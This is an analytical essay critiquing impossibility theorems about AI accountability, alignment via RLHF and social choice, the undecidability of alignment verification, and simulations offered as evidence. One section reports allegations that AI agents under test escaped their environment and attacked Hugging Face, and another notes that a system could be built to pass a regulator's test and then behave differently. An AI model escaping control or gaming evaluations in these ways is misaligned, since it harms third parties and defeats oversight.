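The assumption also makes one of the axioms, Attributability, redundant. If people who can't affect an outcome always give it a probability of zero, the Foreseeability Bound alone is enough to deny them a share. Tibebu and Shemtaga offer an example to show that Attributability is independent of the other axioms, but it includes an agent that Faithfulness rules out, one who has no effect on the outcome and gives it a probability of 40%.

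This mistake is less serious than the earlier ones, because the contradiction in lines 4 to 6 doesn't depend on faithfulness. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest relaxing the assumption for specialised monitoring agents by separating what an agent knows from what it can change. The same separation would also suit everyone else in the group.

### See whom the definitions leave out

In the first section, the hospital's critic tacitly assumed that only three clinicians could bear responsibility. The accountability theorem has a similar restriction in its definition of an agent, which is human if its decisions come from biological cognition and artificial if they come from algorithms. A hospital, a software vendor or a bank is neither, so it can't have a share of the responsibility under this definition.

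The proof narrows the list further in line 1, where some outcome depends only on the members of the cycle. The argument for this line relies on the fact that changing an outsider's action doesn't change the rules by which the members respond, but the outsider can still change what they respond to. If a compliance officer outside the cycle lowers a trader's position limit, the trader follows the same rules with the lower limit, and a large loss becomes less likely.

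Line 1 is therefore safe only if nobody outside the cycle influences anyone inside it. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe their trading firm as densely connected, which suggests that somebody does. At 0.700, three capped shares left 10% unassigned. If the compliance officer can affect the loss and gives it a probability of 20%, the officer can take that 10%.

Another assumption is hidden in the claim that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility "at a fixed autonomy level". Suppose a trading agent has an executive autonomy of 0.875 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, for a compound autonomy of 0.70. The firm makes the agent share its forecasts with its supervisor, which reduces epistemic autonomy to 0.7 and the product to about 0.61. The agent can still do everything it could before, but the firm is now below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept this but count it as a reduction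 in autonomy. So transparency can help, and the claim that it can't is true only because of how they define autonomy.

### Little information does not mean a low probability

Lemma 1 has a gap even if we accept the paper's definitions, and this makes the definitions matter more. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that because the AI agents act on private beliefs, a member's knowledge can remove at most a share 1 − Λ of the uncertainty about the outcome. They conclude from this that the member can't give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ.

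Those are different quantities. Suppose the three-member trading cycle makes a small loss on 95% of days, and nothing any member knows in the morning helps predict which days. Their knowledge removes none of the uncertainty, but each member can still assign a 95% probability to a loss because losses are so common. With Λ at 0.700, the lemma would cap that probability at 30%.

A small change turns the example into a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose the group consists of one trader and two highly autonomous AI agents, who influence each other in a cycle. Every day ends in a gain or a loss, and each member's choice moves the probability of a loss only between 49% and 51%. Every member then gives each result a probability of about 50%, however high the agents' compound autonomy is. A rule that assigns a third of the responsibility to each member satisfies Attributability, the Foreseeability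 Bound and Completeness, as well as Non-Vacuity for any minimum up to a third. So a legitimate rule exists even though the group is above the threshold.

The appendix contains a better inequality. It says that a member's probability for an outcome is at most

*P* + √(*I*/2),

where *P* is how likely the outcome is anyway and *I* measures how much the member's action and knowledge change the odds. The term *P* then disappears from the stated result without explanation. If we keep it, the cap depends on how rare the outcome is. When members know nothing special, *I* is zero and the cap is simply *P*, so three members' shares can't total 100% if the outcome has a probability below one third. This is the surgeon's problem again, and it has more to do with rare outcomes than with autonomous machines.

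Redefining foreseeability as the share of the uncertainty that a person's knowledge removes would save the lemma's proof, because the step from information to the cap would then follow directly. But it would also make the axiom unacceptable. Suppose a manager approves a procedure that everyone knows will injure 95% of patients, and the manager can't tell which patients will escape injury. On the new definition, the manager has no foresight and so bears no responsibility for any of the injuries.

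The lemma also extends the definition of epistemic autonomy beyond its original use. The definition compares an AI agent's beliefs with those of its human supervisor, but the lemma applies the resulting limit on prediction to every member of the cycle. Another AI agent with access to the same private data might predict the first one very well. And in a cycle of one person and one AI agent, the limit would apply to the agent's ability to predict the outcome of its own choices, even though it knows its own private beliefs.

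### A maximum is not an amount

According to the paper, a legitimate rule always exists below the threshold. The proof (Corollary 5) divides responsibility in proportion to each member's probability for the outcome. In the example, the physician and the tool each have a probability of 10%, so each receives half the responsibility. This satisfies Completeness but breaks the Foreseeability Bound, because 50% is more than 10%. The method works only if the members' probabilities total at least 100%.

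Lemma 1 can't establish that, because it provides only an upper limit. For the hospital, Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate a "total epistemic budget" of 3 × 0.825 = 2.475 and compare it with the required 1. But 2.475 is the most the total could be, and the actual total could still be below 1. For example, the hospital's three members might each give a rare complication a probability of 2%, which makes the total 0.06.

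To fill this gap, the proof uses a legal test for causation known as NESS, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the test requires the members' probabilities to cover all of the responsibility, and so to total at least 1. But NESS tests whether an act contributed to a harm that occurred, and two people can both pass it even if the harm had been very unlikely. The proof also needed to show that Completeness is achievable, but it does so using the same test that supposedly justifies Completeness.

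Without Corollary 5, the threshold doesn't separate possible cases from impossible ones. The physician and the tool fail the axioms at any level of autonomy, including zero, and the traders with even odds satisfy them above the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga still recommend the threshold to organisations as a diagnostic instrument, and they use the same formula in their 3,000 simulated cases.

### Which variations change the result

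Tibebu and Shemtaga also weaken their axioms. If a rule has to allocate only a share γ of the responsibility, the threshold rises from 1 − 1/|*C*| to 1 − γ/|*C*|. For the trading firm, a γ of one half raises it from about 0.67 to 0.83. The algebra is right given Lemma 1, and the result is more useful than a flat claim of impossibility because it shows how much responsibility would have to go unassigned at a given level of autonomy.

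They argue for keeping γ at 1, partly because the accountability scholar Mark Bovens treats unassigned responsibility as a failure of governance, though they acknowledge that the choice is normative. They also argue that the law has rejected partial allocation, citing joint and several liability. But this doctrine fits Completeness poorly. If three defendants are each liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, their shares total 300%, and the axiom requires exactly 100%.

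Another variation limits the group's total responsibility instead of each person's share. The limit is the best-informed member's probability plus whatever the group gains by pooling its knowledge. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the impossibility then survives at a higher threshold, but whether the threshold is higher depends on the gain from pooling. For three traders with caps of 30%, the original axiom allows a total of 90%. The new limit is 30% plus the gain, so it allows more only if pooling adds more than 60 percentage points.

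Another variation comes from traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, in which responsibility belongs to people collectively. Here Attributability requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the impossibility "dissolves entirely". But that also requires dropping faithfulness, under which the people outside the cycle still give the outcome a probability of zero, so the Foreseeability Bound still limits their share to zero. If we drop it, and each of the 15 other members of the trading firm at 0.700 gives the outcome a probability of 1%, together they can take on the missing 10%.

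The paper itself contains good evidence that the result depends on a particular way of assigning responsibility to individuals. It suggests assigning responsibility to coalitions as a way forward. Whether anyone needs this method depends on whether existing institutions use the axioms.

### Foreseeability in the law

In negligence cases, courts treat foreseeability mainly as a test that a defendant passes or fails. They ask whether a reasonable person would have anticipated this kind of harm and taken precautions. A physician who ignores an easy precaution against a 10% risk may have to compensate the patient for the whole loss, not a tenth of it.

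Some courts also divide fault among defendants in percentages that total 100%, which resembles Completeness. But these percentages compare the defendants with one another. If two people are equally careless about a 10% risk, a jury can assign each of them 50% of the fault. The shares can always total 100% because the probability of the harm doesn't limit them.

Tibebu and Shemtaga base the Foreseeability Bound partly on legal writing about proportional causation, which holds that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Suppose a factory releases a chemical and a neighbour falls ill. Experts later estimate a 60% chance that the chemical was the cause, so under proportional liability the factory pays 60% of the damages. Beforehand, the probability that this neighbour would fall ill might have been one in a thousand. The axiom uses this earlier probability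 instead of the 60%.

Strict liability is even further from the axiom, because it doesn't require the defendant to have been careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this kind of liability to software, including AI systems, and treats their developers as manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*), which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*).

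Suppose a patient suffers a €100,000 injury because two AI products from different companies, a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender, were both defective. The directive differs from the theorem in several ways:

- **Who can be liable:** a manufacturer can be a company, and this includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use, so a hospital that built its own model could qualify.
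- **How much they owe:** the two companies can be jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the full €100,000 from either one. The company that pays can then pursue the other for a contribution.
- **Other people's mistakes:** if a physician's error also contributed to the injury, this doesn't reduce what the companies owe the patient.
- **Hard-to-explain systems:** the patient normally has to prove the defect and the causal link. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company rebuts the presumption.

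Foreseeability still has a limited role. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers its reasonably foreseeable use, the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, and its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defence for specific categories of product. These provisions can affect whether a company is liable, but none sets its share equal to a probability.

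The directive doesn't satisfy Completeness either. If the treatment was as safe as people are entitled to expect and the patient belongs to the unlucky 10%, there may be nobody liable under it. It also excludes purely economic losses, so it wouldn't help a client of the trading firm. For victims of defective products who can't recover damages from anyone, it lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money. These schemes resemble the insurance fund in the toy example, and they show that legislators can leave a gap in liability and still provide for the victim.

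### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 shows how differently lawyers use the word "foreseeable". In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the filing as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

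The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In the next paragraph, it says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". These statements are hard to reconcile under the theorem's definition, because if nobody can predict the agents, OpenAI's staff would have little foresight and therefore little responsibility. The state argues that the unpredictability made the danger foreseeable, even if OpenAI didn't know which agent would attack which website on which day. OpenAI allegedly knew that its models could take destructive actions, removed safeguards during testing, and used a test environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight.

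The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A record like that is relevant to whether a company should have expected another incident, whatever the chance that any one test would go wrong.

The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and allows for up to 100 other defendants the state has not yet identified. The state accuses them of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It wants court orders to stop the practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. None of this requires the court to divide 100% of the responsibility for the attack among engineers and AI agents.

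These are allegations, and the state may lose. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But the company would have to defend itself on the facts and on California law, and showing that several people's probabilities total less than 1 would not be a defence.

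Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. The complaint relies on negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. So a plaintiff can pursue a company and an individual together under several standards, only some of which depend on what the defendant could foresee.

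### What survives

The arithmetic in the accountability theorem is correct, and we can state the conflict without Lemma 1. For any type of outcome, Attributability, the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness conflict exactly when the probabilities of everyone who can affect that outcome add up to less than 1. This result would matter to an organisation that actually assigned responsibility this way, and it applies to surgeons as much as to AI agents.

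The concern behind the theorem is also reasonable. When people and AI agents keep reacting to one another, it can be hard for any of them to predict the result, and a legal system that relied only on individual fault might leave victims with nobody to sue. Tibebu and Shemtaga advise organisations not to let AI agents adapt to their human reviewers within the same round of decisions. That restriction may well make outcomes easier to predict, but the case for it would have to come from evidence about how such systems fail and how courts treat the people and companies behind them.

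## Check which cases the theorem covers

Chouldechova's fairness theorem applies to each case separately, so a single pair of groups with different base rates is enough for the conflict to arise. Many other impossibility theorems show only that no single method works in every possible case, which is a weaker result. Each case that people actually face may still have a method that works.

In *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) use "Arrovian impossibility" to mean that no single rule meets a requirement in all cases, and "impasse" to mean a particular case in which no decision meets it. They prove that an impasse always produces an Arrovian impossibility, but that an Arrovian impossibility can occur without an impasse. If we can check the requirement by looking at one case and its decision, as we can with equal error rates, an Arrovian impossibility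 also implies an impasse, because if every case had an acceptable decision, a rule could list one for each case. But some requirements compare a rule's decisions in different cases, and then a list of decisions that are acceptable case by case may not meet them.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a developer asks three people to rank three ways for a chatbot to answer a medical question. Answer A gives direct advice, B gives only general information, and C declines and suggests seeing a doctor.

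| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, so whichever answer the developer picks, most of the people prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

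Arrow's theorem covers every other procedure as well. With three or more options, no procedure for combining people's rankings meets all five of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted Domain:** the procedure can handle any combination of rankings.
- **Social Ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
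- **Nondictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives:** the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

A three-way tie is an acceptable answer to the case in the table, but the same procedure runs into trouble with another case. Suppose the three people change their rankings to ABC, BAC and ACB. Each person's order of A and B, and of B and C, is unchanged. Independence therefore keeps A level with B and B level with C, so A must be level with C. But all three people now prefer A to C, so Weak Pareto requires A to be higher.

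The second case is easy by itself, because majority voting ranks the answers A, B, C. Each case has an acceptable result, and the contradiction comes from Independence, which links them. Arrow proved that every procedure except a dictatorship leads to some contradiction of this kind.

Each of three people can rank three options in 13 ways, counting ties, so Unrestricted Domain requires the procedure to handle 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. Arrow included this condition because people often have to choose a procedure before they know what anyone will prefer. A developer who has already collected the rankings for a single decision faces only one combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow's theorem doesn't limit such a choice.

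### Two exits

The first way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to show that some preferences won't occur. The answers can be ordered from most to least direct as A, B, C. Preferences are single-peaked if everyone has a favourite answer in this order and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Person 3 breaks this pattern by ranking B, the middle answer, last. If Person 3 ranked the answers C, B, A instead, majorities would prefer B to both A and C, and C to A, so the majority ranking would be B, C, A.

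Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the preferences in Condorcet's paradox are not single-peaked however we arrange the options. With three options, single-peaked preferences require a middle option that nobody ranks last, but in the table somebody ranks each answer last.

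This exit is most plausible when people care about one thing, such as cost or strictness. Chatbot answers also differ in tone, length and accuracy, and majority voting is usually unstable when people weigh several dimensions. Ruling out some preferences doesn't always prevent cycles. Suppose three selfish people vote on how to divide $100 among themselves, and the options are (60, 40, 0), (0, 60, 40) and (40, 0, 60). Nobody prefers less money, but the majorities still form a cycle. A different procedure, such as ranking divisions by how equal they are, would avoid it. How often real preferences form cycles is an empirical question for the next section.

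The second exit is to use information about how strongly people feel. These scores out of 10 produce the same three rankings as before:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Answer A now wins, mainly because person 3 likes it almost as much as C. Arrow's framework excludes this information because Arrow thought that comparing different people's utilities was meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen replied that such comparisons may be justified when a planner is assessing people's welfare rather than just counting votes.

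Scores also let people cheat. If person 2 raises their score for C from 2 to 10, C wins with 20 points, and they prefer C to A. So using scores to get around the theorem works only if the scores mean roughly the same thing for everyone and there is some reason to expect honest answers.

### What Arrow's theorem implies for AI alignment

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, acknowledges that Arrow's theorem may not bind AI systems. He has two constraints in mind. The first is the ban on comparing people's preferences, which a designer could drop. The second, that people must have no incentive to misreport their preferences, is a condition of a related theorem rather than Arrow's.

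Eckersley relies instead on theorems about population ethics, many of them due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One shows that four attractive principles lead to a cycle. In numbers of our own, the argument goes like this:

1. Some population of very happy people, say a million at welfare level 90, is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Raising the million to level 91 and adding any number of people at level 1 does not make things worse.
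3. If we add enough people, giving everyone level 2 would be at least as good as that unequal mixture.
4. Giving everyone level 3 would be better still.

The huge population at level 3 is therefore better than the million at level 90, which contradicts line 1.

Eckersley anticipates the objection that present AI systems don't make choices on this scale. He replies that the same tensions already affect bureaucracies and decision-support tools, and that a chain of small decisions can have large consequences. He seems right about the tensions, but the contradiction needs line 2, which adds a great many people. Line 2 doesn't apply to a hospital tool that decides which of 50 patients to treat first. It might apply to a system that advises a government on fertility or climate policy, and for such systems Eckersley proposes objectives that allow for uncertainty.

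*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge pairs of outputs against each other, developers train a "reward model" to predict those judgments, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Mishra concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible.

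Mishra lists four of Arrow's five axioms and omits Unrestricted Domain, the condition a critic would most want to examine. In his numerical example, 30% of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Majorities then form a cycle, with 55% preferring 1 to 2, 75% preferring 2 to 3, and 70% preferring 3 to 1. This could happen, but Mishra offers no evidence that the people who rate chatbot outputs have such preferences.

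Even if they do, the theorem doesn't force a developer to appoint a dictator, because a developer who uses a reward model has given up Independence. The model gives each output one score based on all the comparisons together, so a change in how people rate one output can affect how the model ranks two others.

Mishra also uses Sen's theorem that no procedure can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide a matter private to them. In Mishra's illustration, a model can call a political party fascist (output 1), deny that it is (output 2), or stay neutral (output 3). Reviewer A ranks these 3, 1, 2 and reviewer B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra says that respecting individual rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency.

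Sen's theorem is true, but Mishra's example doesn't produce the contradiction. The ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the only preference the reviewers share, which is for 3 over 1. To get the contradiction, we have to change B's ranking to 1, 2, 3, so that both reviewers prefer 1 to 2. Mishra's argument also assumes that everyone must receive the same output, whereas a chatbot can answer different users differently. Mishra accepts something close to this and recommends models aligned with particular groups.

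The more recent *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) tries to identify exactly which cases cause the conflict. It studies decisions based on a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues, where only some combinations of results are permissible. For yes-or-no issues, such as which of two outputs is better, a form of majority voting works well. It selects the permissible combination that agrees with the most sampled opinions. If we apply this to Mishra's percentages and permit only consistent rankings, it selects 2, 3, 1, which agrees with 63% of all pairwise comparisons.

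Qiu proves an impossibility like Arrow's if some issue allows enough freedom in how its outcomes are ranked. To check this, one can draw an arrow from one outcome to another whenever it is always permissible to move the first above the second without changing anything else. There is enough freedom if the arrows form a loop through at least three outcomes.

In Qiu's example, a jury recommends acquittal, community service or prison for two burglars, one who stole $5,000 and one who stole $50,000. It would be unfair to punish the smaller theft more harshly. The jury can therefore always move a milder sentence up the ranking for the smaller theft, but not always a harsher one, so this constraint creates no loop. A third defendant, charged with an unrelated fraud, has no such constraint, so all the arrows exist and the impossibility applies.

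An analyst who has drawn the arrows can quickly check for a loop. But finding none doesn't guarantee that a good procedure exists. Qiu proves only that, for every loop-free pattern, at least one set of permissible results allows such a procedure.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) avoids Arrow's theorem by using the strength of people's preferences. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, a developer can maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. The paper illustrates this with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. Anyone who shares Arrow's doubts about adding up utilities will reject the method, but his theorem doesn't show that it fails.

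### Why no test works for all programs

Claims that nobody can verify an AI system's alignment usually rest on the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Suppose someone writes a checker that correctly predicts, for every program, whether it will halt. A programmer can then write a program called Contrary that runs the checker on its own code. Contrary runs forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will run forever. So no checker is right about every program, as Alan Turing proved in the 1930s.

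Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Alignment appears to be such a property. Suppose a tester could decide whether any program is aligned, and that a program that never produces any output doesn't count as aligned. We could then find out whether an arbitrary program P halts:

1. Write a wrapper program that first runs P and hides its output.
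2. If P finishes, the wrapper goes on to behave exactly like a system already known to be aligned.
3. If P never finishes, the wrapper never produces any output, so it isn't aligned.
4. The wrapper is therefore aligned exactly when P halts, so the tester would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

If silence does count as aligned, the same argument works with a misaligned system in line 2.

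The theorem applies to a test that must be right about all programs, including ones no hospital would buy, such as Contrary and the wrapper. It doesn't rule out verifying a particular program. For example, anyone can confirm that a program that answers every question with "ask your doctor" never recommends a dangerous dose. The theorem also covers only what programs do, not how their code is written, so a regulator can always check whether a program exceeds a certain length.

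*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* overlooks this distinction. It argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But being able to express hard cases doesn't make every case hard. For example, a programming language that lets people write undecidable programs also lets them write a program that just prints the number 7.

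### Systems that engineers can check

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and recommend building systems that fall outside its hard cases. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. If its inputs are *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and an engineer can in principle test each one.

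With 20-bit inputs, that means about a million tests. A prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each has about 10^2408 possible versions. Testing them all would solve the problem in theory but is impossible in practice, which is why Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems to be safe from the start. Engineers can build a system from parts they have already proved safe, or add a filter that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a safe default.

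The filter's guarantee covers only the bad outputs it can recognise, so someone still has to define a bad output correctly. Melo and colleagues also warn that loops can remove the guarantee that a system halts. Even if a language model stops after a fixed number of words, a program that lets it call itself repeatedly as an agent may never stop. Limiting the total number of steps restores the guarantee, though they stress that a system can halt and still be misaligned.

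Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this isn't enough for a general AI that rewrites itself. He agrees that an engineer can, in principle, check one fixed finite system. But he argues that no algorithm can certify a property for all finite systems, or determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after a system next changes itself.

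This is a useful correction for anyone who plans to certify a system once and then let it modify itself freely. But here too, a result that holds "in general" can have exceptions. If a system can rewrite everything except its output filter, whatever the filter enforces will survive every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita counts a filter like this as a sacrifice, usually of the system's freedom to change, but a regulator may be happy to require it.

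### The cost of the worst case

Other theorems allow that a method exists but conclude that it would take too much computation. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that no RLHF system can have all of these properties:

- ***ε*-representativeness:** the estimate of how much people value the system's behaviour is within *ε* of the true average for the population.
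- **Polynomial tractability:** the data and computation needed grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and the precision required.
- ***δ*-robustness:** if we draw a disturbance at random, such as an attack or a change in how people use the system, the average value stays above a set minimum with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

They state that representativeness and robustness together require a number of operations on the order of at least

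*κ* × 2^*d* / (*ε*² × *n* × *δ*),

where *d* is the number of dimensions of context. They put the total at between 10^16 and 10^51 operations. For *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.001, 50 dimensions and an *n* of one million, the formula gives about 10^16 if *κ* is 1. If an operation is one arithmetic step, a current AI chip can do that many in well under a minute. With 166 dimensions, the formula gives about 10^51, which is far beyond all the computers on Earth. So whether the task is trivial or impossible depends almost entirely on the choice of *d*.

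Sahoo and colleagues also don't define *κ* in the formula, and they describe their complexity arguments as sketches. If *n* is the size of the population, as their discussion implies, the bound gets smaller as the population grows, although they argue that larger populations make the task harder.

The definitions are also much easier to satisfy than the argument makes them appear. *ε*-representativeness only concerns an average. If people score one fixed system between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,000 people is enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Comparing many possible systems would take more data, and a random sample of the world is hard to get, but neither problem requires 10^51 operations. Satisfying the definition also doesn't protect minorities, since a system that half the population loves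 and half hates can have a perfectly accurate average.

Similarly, *δ*-robustness concerns randomly drawn disturbances. If 3,000 random disturbances cause no failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001. The cost argument instead requires the system to withstand the worst disturbance. Sahoo and colleagues note that finding it is NP-hard for arbitrary sets of disturbances, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. But people routinely solve many instances of NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes.

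The factor 2^*d* makes sense if every combination of context features needs separate treatment. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 10^15 combinations. But if people's judgments depend only on the individual features and on how pairs of them interact, a developer has to estimate just 1,276 numbers: 50 for the features, 1,225 for the pairs and one for the starting level. Only data on people's judgments can show whether human values are that regular.

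Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources required in particular settings. They say current systems could improve a great deal before reaching any theoretical limit, and they worry that developers will use the result to excuse biased systems. A developer who did so would have to show that its own system was near the limit.

### Look for the hard case

When a proof shows that no method works in every case, its relevance to a rule depends on whether the proof's hard case occurs in the system the rule governs. An analyst can look for cycles in the rankings of a preference dataset. A regulator running a certification scheme can ask whether developers will submit arbitrary programs or only designs that engineers know how to check. A developer estimating costs can measure how much people's judgments vary with context.

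A hard case that is rare by chance may become common if somebody benefits from it. Attackers search for an input that defeats a filter, so testing it on random inputs is a poor guide to how it will perform against them, and a worst-case theorem may describe their options quite well. Voters can misreport their preferences, as person 2 did. A developer who knows how a regulator's test works can design a system to pass it and behave differently afterwards, much as Contrary does with its checker.

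A rule also has to handle more cases the longer it stays in use. A hospital choosing one diagnostic model for one purpose can check the cases it expects to meet. A legislature writing a procedure for aggregating public preferences about AI can't know what people will want in twenty years, so Arrow's requirement that the procedure handle every possible combination of preferences is much more reasonable there.

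## Decide whether a simulation adds evidence

Researchers sometimes follow an impossibility proof with a computer simulation. Whether the simulation independently confirms the proof depends on what the program calculates. If it only evaluates the theorem's own formulas, even thousands of cases will produce no exceptions, whether or not the proof is sound.

### Three thousand groups without an exception

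Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their accountability theorem on synthetic instances, which are examples a computer generates from a distribution the researcher chose. Each instance in the main experiment is an invented group of five people and five AI agents. The program randomly generates the agents' autonomy scores, between 0 and 1, and the links that determine who influences whom. It creates 1,000 groups at each of three edge densities (30%, 50% and 70%), where edge density is the probability that any possible link from one member to another exists.

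For each group, the program finds |*C*|, the size of the smallest mixed cycle of people and AI agents, and Λ, the lowest compound autonomy in such a cycle. From these it calculates the threshold, 1 − 1/|*C*|, and the deficit, 1 − |*C*| × (1 − Λ), which is the share of responsibility that nobody can take. The paper reports that the deficit was zero for every group below the threshold and positive for every group above it.

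A few lines of algebra show why:

1. The deficit is positive when |*C*| × (1 − Λ) is less than 1.
2. Dividing by |*C*|, this happens when 1 − Λ is less than 1/|*C*|.
3. That is the same as saying that Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|*C*|, which is the threshold.

So the experiment compares an inequality with its own rearrangement, and only a bug or a rounding error could have produced a violation. It is like drawing 3,000 random numbers and checking that *x* is greater than 2 whenever 3*x* is greater than 6.

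A second experiment has the same problem. The paper also combines four kinds of autonomy into a summary index, using adjustable weights. The program tried 100 sets of weights on each of 1,000 groups, and changing the weights never moved a group across the threshold. But the weights don't appear in the formula for Λ or in the threshold, so they couldn't have affected this result.

The main experiment "confirmed" a false claim, which is the clearest sign that it could not fail. According to the paper, the results support Corollary 5, under which a legitimate rule always exists below the threshold. The hospital discussed earlier, whose three members each give a rare complication a probability of 2%, is a counterexample. The program could not have found such a case because it never calculates what anyone can foresee or attempts to divide the responsibility.

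Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge part of this, writing that the experiments verify the model's "internal consistency" and "do not constitute empirical validation" of its adequacy for real systems. They are less careful in the abstract, where they write that the experiments "confirm all theoretical predictions". Even "internal consistency" seems too strong, since the program assumes Lemma 1 and checks only the algebra after it.

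### When passing a test counts as evidence

A standard way to weigh a result is the likelihood ratio, the probability of getting the result if a claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose we think the accountability theorem is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. The program will report no violations whether or not the theorem is right, so the ratio is 1/1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1, even with three million groups.

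Suppose instead that a test has a 90% chance of exposing an error if there is one, and never reports an error that isn't there. A correct theorem always passes, and a wrong one has a 10% chance of passing. A pass is therefore 10 times as likely if the theorem is right, so it raises even odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a similar standard for simulations, proposed by the philosopher Wendy Parker. She borrows the idea of a "severe test" from the philosophy of experiment and asks whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give this result if the hypothesis were false. The result for the 3,000 groups does not meet this standard.

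The number 3,000 sounds impressive partly because it would be strong evidence in a different kind of test. In the previous section, 3,000 random disturbances without a failure showed with about 95% confidence that a system's failure rate was below 0.1%, because a system with a 0.1% failure rate would pass 3,000 independent trials in a row only about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three because, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

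The rule is useful where nobody has a proof. A correct proof already shows that the failure rate is zero, even for cases a random sampler would almost never draw, so a limit of 0.1% adds nothing. If the proof is in doubt, random trials can help, but each trial has to check the claim itself, and the limit applies only to the kinds of case the researcher sampled.

### Percentages that come from the sampler

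A third experiment used smaller groups of three people and two AI agents. This time the program drew the agents' executive and epistemic autonomy from Beta(5, 1), a distribution that favours high values and averages about 0.83. Tibebu and Shemtaga also varied the minimum share that Non-Vacuity requires at least one member to have. They report that 6.9% of the groups were above the threshold when the minimum was 1%, and 27.2% when it was 50%.

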